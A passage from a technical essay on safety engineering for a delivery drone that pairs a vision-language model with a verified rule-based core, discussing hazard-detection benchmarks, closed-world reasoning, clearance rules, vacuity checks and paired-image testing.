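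Performance also varies widely with the task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets puzzles that require repeated looks across an image, such as counting its separate regions. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85, or 10.6 percent, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. Yet in *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 percent of questions about what is near something, compared with 71.3 percent for people. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative. A drone's model might well be better than a person at judging whether the woman is within two metres of the landing point, and worse at searching a crowded park for her. Designers therefore need results for the questions they will ask, on pictures taken from the height at which the drone will fly.

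### Hazards in the kitchen

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the drone's problem by testing whether models for household robots notice a danger while busy with another job. The study put hazards into simulated kitchens, such as a phone in a sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. One copy of a model acted as a safety judge and named any hazard in view. Another copy carried out the kitchen task and had to deal with the hazard first. In some runs the models also received an accurate text description of the objects in the picture. Of the 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best.

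| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Named the hazard when asked | Dealt with it during the task |
|---|---|---|
| All hazards, image only | 52.5% | 33.1% |
| All hazards, image and text | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Fire hazards, image and text | 100% | 100% |
| Unsanitary conditions, image and text | 92.9% | 28.6% |
| Fall and trip hazards, image and text | 76.5% | 11.8% |

The researchers ran this model on only 100 examples, so the rows for single hazards rest on small numbers. The drop from the first column to the second also mixes failures to notice a hazard with failures to choose the right action after noticing it. In the drone, the verified core chooses the action, so the front end's job is more like the safety judge's. That favours the two-part design, provided the designers ask the front end about hazards directly. But given only the image, Gemini missed nearly half the hazards even when asked. An accurate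 description added 40 points, but the drone won't be given one of the lawn.

It also helps to have the model list the risks before it plans. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 161 household tasks with 388 risks, some of which appear only after the robot has started, such as when it opens a cupboard and finds that the plate it needs is dirty. One prompt told the models to consider possible hazards, and another told them to list the risks first and then plan. Listing the risks improved safety by 9.3 percent on average but reduced task success by 9.4 percent. The effect on Qwen2.5-VL-72B was larger. The share of safety conditions it met rose from 42 to 68 percent overall, and from 19 to 53 percent for precautions needed before a risky step. Checking a lawn is a precaution of this kind. The model's task success fell from 67 to 49 percent. That loss should be smaller in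 the drone, because its model doesn't also have to plan the delivery.

Language models miss most hazards when they have to look for them, even if they have no other task. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had models explore simulated homes for up to 20 steps and report anything dangerous, such as paper beside a lit stove or a knife within a child's reach. GPT-5.5 reported 31 percent of the hazards, and no other commercial model reported more. A person who did 50 of the 1,000 inspections found 98 percent.

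GPT-5.5 could recognise these hazards when it had good views and knew what to look for. The researchers had screened them by showing the model ten views of each one and telling it which hazard to expect, and they kept only those it could confirm. A human reviewer checked a fifth of the screened hazards and found no mistakes. When the model lacked good views and didn't know what to look for, it found fewer than a third of the hazards.

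Part of the problem was where GPT-5.5 looked. It spent 58 percent of its actions turning on the spot and walked very little. When the researchers stopped it from walking, its overall score fell by only 2.4 points, from 30.8 to 28.4. The drone's designers can avoid this problem by having ordinary code fly the drone along a fixed path and photograph every candidate spot from several sides, so that the model never has to decide where to look.

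### Three ways to ask

The simplest prompt is a request for a free description, such as "Describe the scene and list anything relevant to landing." Alternatively, the designers can write one fixed question for each trigger fact and have the model answer it for every spot. Or the symbolic core can send the same questions, one spot at a time, when a rule needs the answer.

| | Free description | Every fixed question | Questions from the core |
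|---|---|---|---|
| If the model overlooks the woman | No statement about her | A false "no" | A false "no" |
| If the model skips a fact | Nothing shows it | An answer is missing | An answer is missing |
| Memorial service next door | May appear | Won't appear | Won't appear |
| Questions, with five spots and eight facts | 1 | 40 | 4 for the first spot |

A free description lets the model choose which facts to report. This helps when the scene contains something the designers never thought of, but it also let the model leave out the woman on the lawn. The 2025 experiment limited the description to five features, but designers who do ask for a description shouldn't limit the number of items, because a limit forces the model to leave things out.

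A fixed question, such as "Is any person on the lawn, in any posture and for any reason?", requires the model to report whether someone is there, rather than letting it choose what to mention. The parser can check for a set number of answers and delay the landing if one is missing. Each question should cover one fact and one spot. If the model answers yes to "Are there any people, animals or wires?", the core can't determine which fact to add.

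If the model fails to detect a woman on the lawn, the question only turns the omission into a false denial. The log of a free description would contain no statement about her, but this log explicitly records that `bystander(lawn)` is false. The drone's present rules give the same result in both cases, since the core treats a missing statement as "no". Engineers can measure false denials more easily, because they can ask the model the same question about a thousand pictures of occupied lawns and count the wrong answers. But a false denial is also more convincing than a missing statement. An operator who reads "no person on the lawn" may stop looking, and a rule that relies on explicit denials will fail whenever the model gives a false one.

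Asking more questions also produces more false facts. The drone's list has eight facts, so five candidate spots need 40 questions. If the model wrongly answers yes to 1 percent of them, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false fact is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one delivery in three. If the errors always came together the chance would be 1 percent, and if no two ever did, 40 percent. A false fact is most dangerous when it permits something, as `clear(lawn)` does.

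Letting the core ask reduces the number of questions. Before it tries to land on the lawn, it needs to know about `bystander`, `approaching`, `animal` and `wire` there, but not at the other four spots. With four questions, the chance of a false yes is about 4 percent. If any answer is yes, the core moves on to the next spot and asks again. The answers are also fresh, and the core should send the four questions together to keep them that way. If it asked them one at a time and each took two seconds, the first answer would be about six seconds old when the last arrived. Even on a quiet street, `clear(lawn)` stayed reliable for only 4.3 seconds.

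The checker can prove that the core never intends to land at a spot before it has received answers to all four questions about that spot. It can't prove that the answers are true, so their accuracy has to be measured. The questions also cover only facts that the core's rules mention, so if the rules omit a relevant fact, the core won't request it.

The drone should probably use fixed questions from the core for everything on the fact list, and the single open question for everything else. A free description is still useful for the log, but the model should write it in a separate call and answer the questions from the picture alone, because a model that has just described an empty lawn may answer from its description. None of the kitchen and household tests compares a free description with fixed questions on the same pictures, so the evidence for fixed questions is indirect, and a team should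 run that comparison on its own scenes.

The wording of the question also matters. In 2023 Li, Du and colleagues introduced POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, including some that aren't. Several early models answered yes to nearly everything. If a model has any such bias, "Is anyone on the lawn?" is a much safer question than "Is the lawn empty?", because an automatic yes sends the drone elsewhere instead of letting it land. Current models may no longer have this bias, or may have the opposite one. Engineers can find out by asking both questions about the same pictures and counting how often the answers contradict each other.

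### Leave room for "cannot tell"

Suppose a hedge hides a third of the lawn, and the language model may answer only yes or no when asked whether the lawn is occupied. It has to guess, and "no" is the better guess because most lawns are empty. The core then receives the same answer it would get if the model had seen the whole lawn and found it empty. In effect, the model has applied the closed-world assumption to the part it couldn't see, and searching the core's runs won't reveal this.

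The model needs a third answer besides yes and no, "cannot tell", and a definition of when to use it. The prompt should say "Answer 'cannot tell' if any part of the lawn is hidden, too dark or too small in the picture to rule out a person" rather than "if you are unsure", which doesn't define how much doubt is too much. The parser should pass this answer to the core as a separate fact, such as `unknown(bystander, lawn)`, and never convert it to no. The core also needs a rule for what to do when it receives this fact.

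Models have some ability to recognise when they lack information. In the 2025 experiments, Kilov and colleagues also had assessors judge whether models or lay people better identified further information that might matter. Four of the six models beat the lay people on the familiar stories. On the new ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept an advantage even though it was among the three that did worse at picking out the important features. So a model may overlook something and still identify the gap in its information. But the prompts had every model say what else it would want to know, and a model choosing between "no" and "cannot tell" may hardly ever choose "cannot tell".

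Engineers can check this easily by taking pictures in which the model correctly reports a person and covering the person with a grey box. The right answer changes from "yes" to "cannot tell". If the model answers "no", it is treating what it can't see as absent, and the "cannot tell" option isn't protecting people who are hidden from view. The opposite failure is to answer "cannot tell" about every lawn with a tree on it, which is safe but will soon make the operators want to switch the model off.

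### Fewer inventions can mean fewer facts

Developers have worked hard to stop models from describing things that aren't there. But a model can avoid inventing things by reporting less, so the model with the fewest inventions may not be the best front end. AMBER, another test from 2023, therefore measured both how many of the objects a description named weren't in the picture and how many of the objects in the picture it covered.

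More recent results from Yao and colleagues show the same tension. The rounded numbers of real and false reports here are calculated from the percentages and the 3,000 hazards in their test.

| Model | Hazards it reported | Reports that were correct | Real hazards reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 30.4% | 940 | 2,140 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 29.9% | 41.4% | 900 | 1,270 |
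| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 19.3% | 45.7% | 580 | 690 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 17.8% | 58.9% | 530 | 370 |

From top to bottom, the models' reports become more reliable but less complete. GLM-5V-Turbo, whose reports are the most reliable, makes about 1,770 fewer false reports than GPT-5.5 but misses about 400 more real hazards. That makes it a worse choice for a fact like `bystander`, where an omission is thousands of times worse than a needless diversion, though it might be a better choice for `recipient`.

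The pattern doesn't always hold. Kimi-K2.5 did worse than GLM-5V-Turbo on both measures, and training can improve both. Yao and colleagues retrained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in several ways. In one, they let it make four attempts at each inspection and trained it to prefer the best attempt to the worst. The share of hazards it reported rose from 11.6 to 22.7 percent, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 47.2 to 40.6 percent. Their own method, CueBack, raised the share of hazards reported to 37.1 percent and the share of correct reports to 58.3 percent, which gave the small model a higher overall score than all the commercial ones. The homes and objects in this test were not in its training data, although the simulator was the same.

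CueBack relies on there usually being some sign of a hazard from a distance, before a robot is close enough to be certain. In the training examples, the robot explores until it sees the first sign, suspects a particular hazard, moves closer to confirm it, and only then reports it. A drone could treat the patch of blue behind the roses in the same way. From twenty metres up it would answer "cannot tell", then make a lower pass from the other side of the flower bed, which may settle whether the patch is a sleeve. Even after retraining, the model missed 63 percent of the hazards.

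## Write the rules so that silence does not count as absence

The front end will sometimes leave the woman out, however carefully the designers choose the model and word its questions. The core's second plan then permits landing because the fact is missing. The designers can rewrite the plan so that a missing fact no longer permits landing, though this won't make the model better at spotting people.

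### A convention made for databases

The closed-world assumption suits some kinds of records well. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline's list of flights. If the list has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, a reader concludes that flight 103 doesn't connect them. Another example is a database that records which of four teachers teach which of three students. It needs four entries for the pairs that exist and would need eight more for the pairs that don't. In most subjects, negative facts outnumber positive ones by much more, so leaving them out saves a lot of space.

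The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which a missing entry means "unknown". If someone asks the teaching database who does not teach student B, the open-world answer contains no names, because no entry rules anybody out.

Reiter writes that the closed-world convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". An airline has that knowledge about its flights because it decides which ones exist. The drone's front end lacks it because it has only a few pictures of a garden and doesn't control who enters.

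Reiter also shows that the assumption can contradict the database. Suppose the front end detects a voice and establishes that someone is on the lawn or the driveway, but not which. The core can't prove that anyone is on the lawn, or that anyone is on the driveway, so it treats both as empty, although one must be occupied. Reiter proved that this can't happen if the database contains no statements with an "or" between positive facts. Gwendolen's beliefs contain no such statements, but this means the core can't store the warning and still treats both spots as empty. The front end should write `bystander` for both.

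A program applies the assumption through negation as failure, a rule by which it concludes "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. In *Negation as Failure*, Clark (1978) showed that any negative conclusion reached this way also follows from a "completed" version of the database, which treats the listed facts and rules as the only ones. So the program behaves as if every list ended with "and there are no others".

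The theorem provers used on logic benchmarks do not treat an unstated fact as false, so when a premise is lost they usually return "uncertain" rather than a permission.

### How the rescue robot comes to believe the area is empty

The search-and-rescue program that Dennis and colleagues published goes a step further than the drone and turns a missing fact into a positive belief. Here are its main lines, slightly simplified, with S and T standing for squares of the grid:

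```
B unchecked(S)  :-  B square(S), ~B at(S), ~B empty(S), ~B human(S)
B area_empty    :-  no S has B square(S) and ~B empty(S)

+!leave : { no B at(S), B unchecked(T) }              ←  +at(T), move_to(T)
+!leave : { B at(S), ~B human(S), B unchecked(T) }    ←  +empty(S), -at(S), +at(T), move_to(T)
+!leave : { B at(S), ~B human(S), no B unchecked(T) } ←  +empty(S), -at(S)
+!leave : { B at(S), B human(S) }                     ←  +found
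+!leave : { B area_empty }                            ←  +leave
```

The two lines with `:-` let the robot draw conclusions from its beliefs. The robot counts a square as unchecked if it isn't in that square now and has recorded neither `empty` nor `human` for it. It counts the whole area as empty once it has recorded `empty` for every square on its list.

The other lines are plans for the goal of leaving. At the start the robot has no position, so it picks an unchecked square and goes there. If it has no belief that a human is in its square, and other squares are still unchecked, it records the square as empty and moves to the next. On the last square it does the same but doesn't move on. If its sensors report a human, it records that it has found someone. Once it believes the area is empty, it adds the belief that it can leave, which is named `leave` in the listing and `can_leave` in the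 verified property.

Suppose a survivor lies buried under the fifth square of a three-by-three grid and the sensors don't detect her. The guard `~B human(S)` is satisfied, so the plan adds `empty(S)`. The robot ends up with nine `empty` beliefs, none from a sensor, because the sensors can report only that a human is there. It concludes `area_empty` and leaves. It won't go back to the fifth square, because a square recorded as empty no longer counts as unchecked.

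In this run, the robot believes that it can leave and that the area is empty, so the property that Dennis and colleagues proved about leaving holds non-vacuously. *Verifying autonomous systems* acknowledges that "the robot could be wrong" in exactly this case.

Dennis and colleagues name the closed-world assumption and use it to establish that the agent does not believe something. That use is sound because the agent's memory is a complete record of its own beliefs. If `human(S)` isn't in that memory and doesn't follow from what is, the robot doesn't believe it. The mistake comes in the next step, when the plan treats "no belief about a human here" as "this square is empty". In the drone, the same step leads from `~B bystander(S)` to `+!land(S)`.

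An engineer shouldn't simply delete every `~B` from the program, because a missing fact sometimes leads to the safe response. In the rule for `area_empty`, for example, a missing `empty(S)` keeps the robot searching. In effect, `empty` is a clearance fact that the core writes for itself without any evidence. The list of squares also needs checking, because if `square(S)` is missing for one corner of the site, the robot never goes there and can still conclude that the area is empty. For each fact that a guard or rule depends on, the engineer should check whether the agent acts more or less dangerously when that fact is missing.

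### Four ways to rewrite the landing rule

In all four versions, the drone keeps its first plan, which rules out any spot with a recorded bystander. The versions differ only in the plan that permits landing.

**Require an explicit denial.** Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second kind of negation to logic programs because the existing kind couldn't deal directly with incomplete information. Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming*, explain the difference with a level crossing. With negation as failure, you cross if you have no information about a train. With explicit negation, you cross only if you have evidence that no train is coming. Programs usually handle the explicit kind as an extra fact, with a constraint that a fact and its denial can't both be true.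 The drone's engineers can add such a fact as well:

```
+!deliver : { B candidate(S), B no_bystander(S), ~B bystander(S) }  ←  +!land(S)
```

The presence of a bystander is now true if the core has `bystander(S)`, false if it has `no_bystander(S)`, and unknown if it has neither. The core could also receive both, perhaps from two cameras. Slota, Baláž and Leite (2014) describe two sensors that contradict each other in this way in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)*. Their program then has no consistent set of conclusions, and someone has to find out which sensor is faulty. Gwendolen wouldn't detect the conflict, because it treats the two names as unrelated. The guard therefore keeps `~B bystander(S)`, so that any report of a person overrides a denial.

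**Require a clearance fact.** The core can handle this almost identically:

```
+!deliver : { B candidate(S), B clear(S), ~B bystander(S) }  ←  +!land(S)
```

A single "no" to the question about people is enough for `no_bystander(S)`, but the front end should check the whole spot for people, animals, wires and anyone approaching before anything writes `clear(S)`. Using one symbol keeps the plan short, but if `clear(S)` is missing, the core can't determine which check failed, so the log also needs the answer to each check.

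**Treat only declared areas as closed.** Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built a planner for a program that carries out tasks on a Unix computer. The command `ls -a` lists every file in a directory. After running it, the planner can treat any unlisted file as absent from that directory, but it has learned nothing about other directories. It therefore keeps a second database of the places where its information is complete. If a fact is missing from the main database, the planner treats it as false where the second database declares completeness and as unknown elsewhere. Etzioni, Golden and Weld (1997), in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*, develop this local closed-world reasoning further. In the drone it would look like this:

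```
+!deliver : { B candidate(S), B surveyed(S), ~B bystander(S) }  ←  +!land(S)
```

Here `surveyed(S)` means that the front end has listed every person at S. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, 2000) suggests that an unmanned aircraft could similarly assume that its software has identified every car in its camera's view. In the paper's more cautious worked example, the aircraft scans a region and then assumes that it has seen every moving vehicle there except grey ones. It can then conclude that it has seen one of the example's four cars, but it can't tell whether it has seen the other three, because one is grey, one may be parked and one is not known to be in view. The drone's designers could make a similar exception for anyone under a tree.

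Unlike `ls -a`, which lists every file, a language model lists only the people it has noticed. If the front end surveys the lawn and overlooks the woman, this rule lets the drone land on her. Local closed-world reasoning is better suited to facts from a complete record, such as the drone's own list of parcels or an official register of closed airspace. Even a complete survey can become incomplete. In the Unix planner, adding a file to the directory can make the planner's information incomplete, but removing one can't. Similarly, someone may walk onto the lawn after the survey, so `surveyed(S)` has to expire just as `clear(S)` does.

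**Take another look.** Slota and colleagues give a program for the level crossing with three rules. You cross if there is evidence that no train is coming, wait if there is evidence of a train, and listen if there is neither. The drone can do the equivalent of listening if the engineers add these plans after the one that requires clearance:

```
+!deliver : { B candidate(S), ~B clear(S), ~B looked_again(S) }  ←  look(S), +looked_again(S)
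+!deliver : { B candidate(S), ~B clear(S), B looked_again(S) }   ←  -candidate(S)
```

The action `look(S)` moves the drone to a different angle, repeats the queries to the front end, and ends when the answers arrive or a time limit passes. If the core still has no clearance, it abandons the spot.

Slota and colleagues point out that when a program updates its beliefs after a train has passed, it should delete `train` but not record that no train is coming, because another may be on its way. When the woman goes indoors, the core should likewise delete `bystander(lawn)` without adding `clear(lawn)`. Deleting the fact would be enough to permit a landing under the drone's original rule, but under the new rules it makes the drone look again.

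This is what each rule does when the woman is on the lawn and the front end fails to report her:

| What the landing rule requires | No statement about her | "Cannot tell" | A false report that nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded bystander (the original) | Lands | Lands | Lands |
| An explicit denial | Does not land | Does not land | Lands |
| A clearance fact | Does not land | Does not land | Lands |
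| A completed survey and no recorded bystander | Lands if the core has `surveyed(lawn)` | Does not land | Lands |
| A clearance fact, with another look | Looks again | Looks again | Lands |

A clearance fact with another look is the best choice for `bystander`. It protects the woman whenever the front end returns no answer, and it gives the drone a second chance to use an empty lawn. None of the rules protects her from a false report that nobody is there.

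### When "clear" means only that the model noticed nobody

The new landing rule satisfies a new property:

□(I land(S) ⇒ B clear(S))

To conclude that the drone never intends to land on anyone, the designers also have to assume

□(B clear(S) ⇒ ¬present(S))

or, in words, that nobody is at a spot the core believes is clear. The original rule needed a different assumption, present(S) ⇒ B bystander(S). Now suppose the model writes `clear(S)` whenever it hasn't noticed anybody. Then B clear(S) is true exactly when B bystander(S) is false, and the new assumption becomes ¬B bystander(S) ⇒ ¬present(S). That is the old assumption turned round. The engineers have rewritten the rule and rerun the proof, but the drone will land on the same people.

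The rewrite helps only when the front end leaves out both facts. This might happen because the parser rejected a line, the model skipped a question, or the model answered "cannot tell" because a hedge hid part of the lawn. In the fleet's 100,000 deliveries, the front end failed to report 20 of the 1,000 people standing on landing spots. Suppose 8 of those failures had causes like these, and in the other 12 the model had a good picture but didn't notice the person. Requiring clearance would prevent the 8 landings but not the other 12.

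If the front end fails to answer as often at empty spots as at occupied ones, the drone will also turn away from 792 of the 99,000 free spots. At $5 per diversion, that costs $3,960, or about $500 for each landing on a person prevented, far less than the $50,000 the designers assigned to such a landing. But the remaining 12 people are among 96,240 spots that the core classifies as clear, a risk of about 1 in 8,000. That is still above 1 in 10,000, the risk beyond which the drone should divert by the designers' own figures.

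Ordinary code, not the model, should write `clear(S)`, and only after confirming that the model has answered "no", rather than "cannot tell", to every fixed question about the spot, and that the pictures cover the spot's whole outline at a resolution that would show a kneeling person. These conditions rule out pictures in which nobody could have recognised the woman. They don't rule out a picture in which she is in plain view and the model overlooks her, so guarding against that requires evidence other than the same model's answers.

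### When the drone never gets clearance

Requiring clearance also creates a risk that the drone will hardly ever deliver anything. Suppose the front end can give a definite "no" to each of the four landing questions at 95 percent of free spots and answers "cannot tell" at the rest. If these failures are independent, the chance that it clears a free spot is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so the drone turns away from about 19 percent of free spots. In the fleet that would be some 18,400 diversions, more than nine times the 1,980 that false reports of bystanders caused. If the failures always came together, the share would be 5 percent, and if no two ever did, 20 percent. A cautious team that required definite answers to 20 questions would, with independent failures, lose 64 percent of free spots.

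The first remedy is to require fewer answers on each flight. Wires seldom move, so a careful survey can record them on a map with an expiry date for the drone to read. This leaves three questions and reduces the share of free spots lost from 19 to 14 percent. The designers should require answers only for facts whose omission lets the drone hurt someone, not for facts whose absence only makes it more cautious. For example, a missing `recipient(S)` already prevents the drone from lowering prescription drugs.

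Another look helps if something temporary, such as glare or a moving branch, caused the doubt. If each question gets an independent second try, the chance that both tries fail is 0.05², or 0.25 percent, and the drone loses only about 1 percent of free spots. But if half the failures have a lasting cause, such as a hedge or a shed, the drone loses at least about 10 percent, however many times it looks from the same side.

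A second landing spot helps too. If both are free and their failures are independent, the drone loses both about 3 percent of the time. Fog would affect both spots at once, so the figure would be much higher on a foggy day.

The drone also has to stop looking at some point. Golden and colleagues describe a program searching for a flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. It queries Alaska Airlines about the airline's own flights and finds none that match. Without the information that this answer is complete, it goes on to query every travel agent it can find, some of them more than once. A drone with no limit on looks could keep circling a garden. A Gwendolen agent keeps trying to achieve a goal until it succeeds, so if the drone could neither land nor give up the spot, it would hover until its battery ran out. The plan that removes a spot after one repeated look prevents this.

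Going home must not depend on a clearance that the front end may fail to give. But a drone with a failing battery may have to land within seconds, with no spot cleared. The three values let the core rank cleared spots first, unknown ones second and spots with a recorded bystander last, much as the aircraft with four ethical principles ranks its plans. The designers should give emergency landing its own goal, such as `land_now(S)`, and prove that the drone adopts it only when it believes the battery is failing. Otherwise the drone could use the emergency plan to get round the clearance rule.

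### What to verify again

According to Dennis and colleagues, engineers must run the model checker again if they change the agent, but if they only learn more about its surroundings, they can revise the assumptions and the deductions that depend on them. Requiring clearance involves both kinds of change, so engineers must rerun the model checker and also revise those assumptions and deductions.

The engineers have to give the model checker every combination of the new facts. With two spots, and `bystander` and `clear` each present or absent at both, there are 16 inputs instead of four, including contradictory ones in which a spot has both facts. If the drone may look at each spot twice, there are up to 256 sequences, which is still a small search.

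The drone would satisfy both landing properties if it never landed or went home, so the engineers should also prove that it doesn't get stuck:

□(B delivering ⇒ ◊(B landed ∨ B returning))

The symbol ◊ means "at some future moment". The checker has to include the runs in which clearance never arrives, and it needs the assumption that every look ends. Dennis and colleagues proved a similar property of the rescue robot's search.

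Expiry causes a subtler problem. Suppose `clear(lawn)` expires halfway down and the core has a plan to abandon the descent. For a cycle or two, before that plan takes effect, the drone still intends to land and no longer believes the lawn is clear. The checker will return this run as a counterexample to I land(S) ⇒ B clear(S), even though the drone is about to do the right thing. A better property for the descent is

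□(¬B clear(S) ⇒ (¬A touch_down(S) U ¬I land(S)))

where A touch_down(S) means that the drone's last action was to touch down at S, and U means "until". Whenever the drone lacks clearance, it must give up its intention to land before it touches down. The engineers need the same form for `bystander(S)`, because someone can walk onto the lawn during the descent.

Finally, the engineers have to measure the front end again, because the proof now depends on how often the core receives `clear(S)` for an occupied spot. The old miss rate is a poor substitute for this false clearance rate. In the fleet, the miss rate was 2 percent and the false clearance rate was 1.2 percent. A front end that reported more people could still have a higher false clearance rate if its code wrote `clear(S)` too readily.

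## Test that the rule is used when it should be

The drone's proof covers every run of the core, including runs in which the rule protecting bystanders never applies, so the team needs to measure how often the rule applies when someone is on the lawn. A model checker can show that the core is able to apply the rule. To measure how often it does so in practice, the team has to run pictures of people through the whole pipeline, from the camera image to the choice of landing spot.

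### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

An "if A then B" property is vacuously satisfied when it holds only because A never occurs. In the 1990s, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, who verified hardware designs at IBM, more generally defined a true property as vacuous if some part of it could be replaced by any formula and the property would stay true. In their experience, about 20 percent of properties passed vacuously in the first checks of a new design, always because of a mistake in the design, the property or the model of the surroundings. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later pointed out in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't consider every vacuity a problem. For example, a rule about lowering parcels holds vacuously on a drone without a winch, and nobody needs to fix it.

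Nobody can try every possible replacement. Kupferman and Vardi showed in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that if the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the property hardest to satisfy. The landing property for the lawn is

□(B bystander(lawn) ⇒ ¬I land(lawn))

Replacing the landing property's conclusion with "false" gives □¬B bystander(lawn), which means the core never believes there is a bystander on the lawn. Replacing its condition with "true" gives □¬I land(lawn), which means the drone never intends to land there. If the checker proves either formula, the landing property holds vacuously. AJPF accepts both formulas, so the drone's engineers can run these checks with the tool they already have.

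Suppose the engineer who sets up the search forgets to include `bystander(lawn)` among the facts the core can receive. The landing property passes, but so does □¬B bystander(lawn), which exposes the mistake. After the engineer adds the fact, the landing property still passes, but □¬B bystander(lawn) fails. The counterexample is a run in which the core receives the fact and removes the lawn from its candidates. Researchers call such a run an interesting witness because it shows the rule being used.

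Rules that a language model writes need this kind of check even more. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a model turn the written policies of an airline and a shop into rules that block an agent's forbidden actions. Some rules relied on information that the action never supplies. Another blocked every tool, including the ones for checking identity, until the customer had proved who they were. Without an automatic check of each rule against the list of tools, most of the final rules for both businesses would have been unusable.

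A core can also do the wrong thing after receiving the right fact. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire in the dark, even though it had the correct facts. Its ethical theory forbade using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers had assigned −1 to turning on the lights, because they use electricity, and +10 to people's safety. People could get out only with the lights on, so the theory ruled out the evacuation. Checking that the home always evacuates people in a fire exposes this fault, which a check that it follows its theory would miss. The drone's engineers should likewise enter the facts of a few named scenes by hand and confirm that the core does what they intended.

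### Why the rule can still go unused in the air

With `bystander(lawn)` among the checker's inputs, the landing property isn't vacuous in the model, but it can still be vacuous in operation. The drone's real deliveries are a small selection of the runs that the checker searched. A property that holds in all of those runs also holds in the real deliveries. But the interesting witness is a single run, which might never occur in a real delivery. If the front end never writes `bystander`, the core gets the input for two empty spots in every delivery and never uses the rule.

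The clearance rule has the same weakness. If the code writes `clear(S)` for every candidate, every landing satisfies □(I land(S) ⇒ B clear(S)), so the rule never prevents a landing.

Dennis and colleagues say that somebody must separately test how the whole system behaves with their satellite software, and that their paper doesn't examine this. For the drone, that means testing it on scenes where the tester already knows who is there. If 1 delivery spot in 100 is occupied, it would take about 30,000 ordinary deliveries to collect 300 occupied spots.

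Ordinary scenes can also be too easy. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that plans a car's path from camera pictures in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. In recorded drives with a stationary object ahead, usually a vehicle parked at the kerb, only 2.5 percent of the model's planned paths hit the object, but none of those scenes required the car to brake. In simulated scenes with an obstacle in the car's own lane, 58.1 percent of the planned paths hit the obstacle.

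### Scenes in pairs

The researchers could attribute those collisions to the obstacle because each simulated scene had a matching version without it. The drone's tester likewise needs two pictures, one of the woman kneeling on the lawn and one that is identical except that she isn't there. The tester runs both through the real front end, parser and core, with the motors disconnected.

| With the woman | Without her | What the pair shows |
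|---|---|---|
| Core has `bystander(lawn)` and rejects the lawn | Drone chooses the lawn | The rule works in this scene |
| Core has `clear(lawn)` and the drone chooses the lawn | Drone chooses the lawn | The front end missed her |
| Core has `bystander(lawn)` and rejects the lawn | Core has `bystander(lawn)` and rejects the lawn | The front end reports something else as a person, perhaps the wheelbarrow |
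| Drone chooses the driveway without `bystander(lawn)` | Drone chooses the driveway | The drone was safe for some other reason |

The last row is the easiest to misread. The drone might choose the driveway because the core considered it first, or because the picture was too blurred for the front end to confirm that the lawn was clear. A test that scored only the landing would count this as a success, even though the drone didn't use the rule protecting bystanders. If the drone avoids the lawn even when it is empty, the pair can't show whether the rule was used, and the tester should change the scene until the drone would normally land on the lawn.

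Planned paths that look right often have no matching reason. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving pictures. They had another model judge whether a planner's stated reasoning and its planned path responded to the hazard. The best planner's path responded in 31.8 percent of scenes, but its reasoning also recognised the hazard and accounted for the path in only 7.6 percent of scenes. The drone's tester can check the reason for a plan more directly by reading which facts the core received and which plan it selected.

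A tester also has to score each fact separately. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) includes a street picture with a black patch over the middle. The model sensibly answers "uncertain" for its decision because the patch could hide hazards, but its list of facts still has `car: false` and `truck: false`. A core that read only the facts would treat the hidden part of the street as free of cars.

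The best pairs are real photographs, taken from one hovering position with and without a volunteer on the lawn. Editing existing photographs is cheaper. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes one object at a time from real driving pictures and fills the gap with realistic background, so that a model doesn't react to an odd-looking patch. But edits often go wrong. For example, an editor might remove the woman but leave her shadow, so the lawn isn't really empty. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made small changes to turn unsafe images into safe ones. An automatic check rejected 72 percent of the edits, and people rejected 23 percent of the rest, which left about one in five.

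Helbling and colleagues also found that the most common mistake on their pairs was to call both images safe, the same mistake a front end makes when it misses the woman, though the models they tested are now old. The tester should send the two pictures to the model in separate calls, since *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that questions about whether an object was present were harder when both pictures were shown together. The drone also never has a matching picture without the woman to compare with.

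### What to vary

The tester then changes one thing at a time and notes when the model leaves out the fact. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) is a good template for testing distance. Its simulated scenes show the same road with a pedestrian at six distances from 5 to 50 metres, and with nobody there. The researchers also asked each question in three other wordings. If rewording "Is any person on the lawn?" changes the drone's answers, a miss rate measured with one wording doesn't apply to another.

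Distance deserves particular attention. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of small models in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, using image sets that differed only in one feature, such as the presence of a pedestrian. The models usually represented an object's presence clearly, but the signal weakened quickly as the object moved away. Sometimes a model gave the wrong answer even though the information was there. A team that can inspect its model's activity can use the same method to tell whether the front end missed the woman or the model answered "no" despite detecting her. More training on distant figures is a natural remedy for a missing signal, but may do little for a model that has the signal and doesn't use it.

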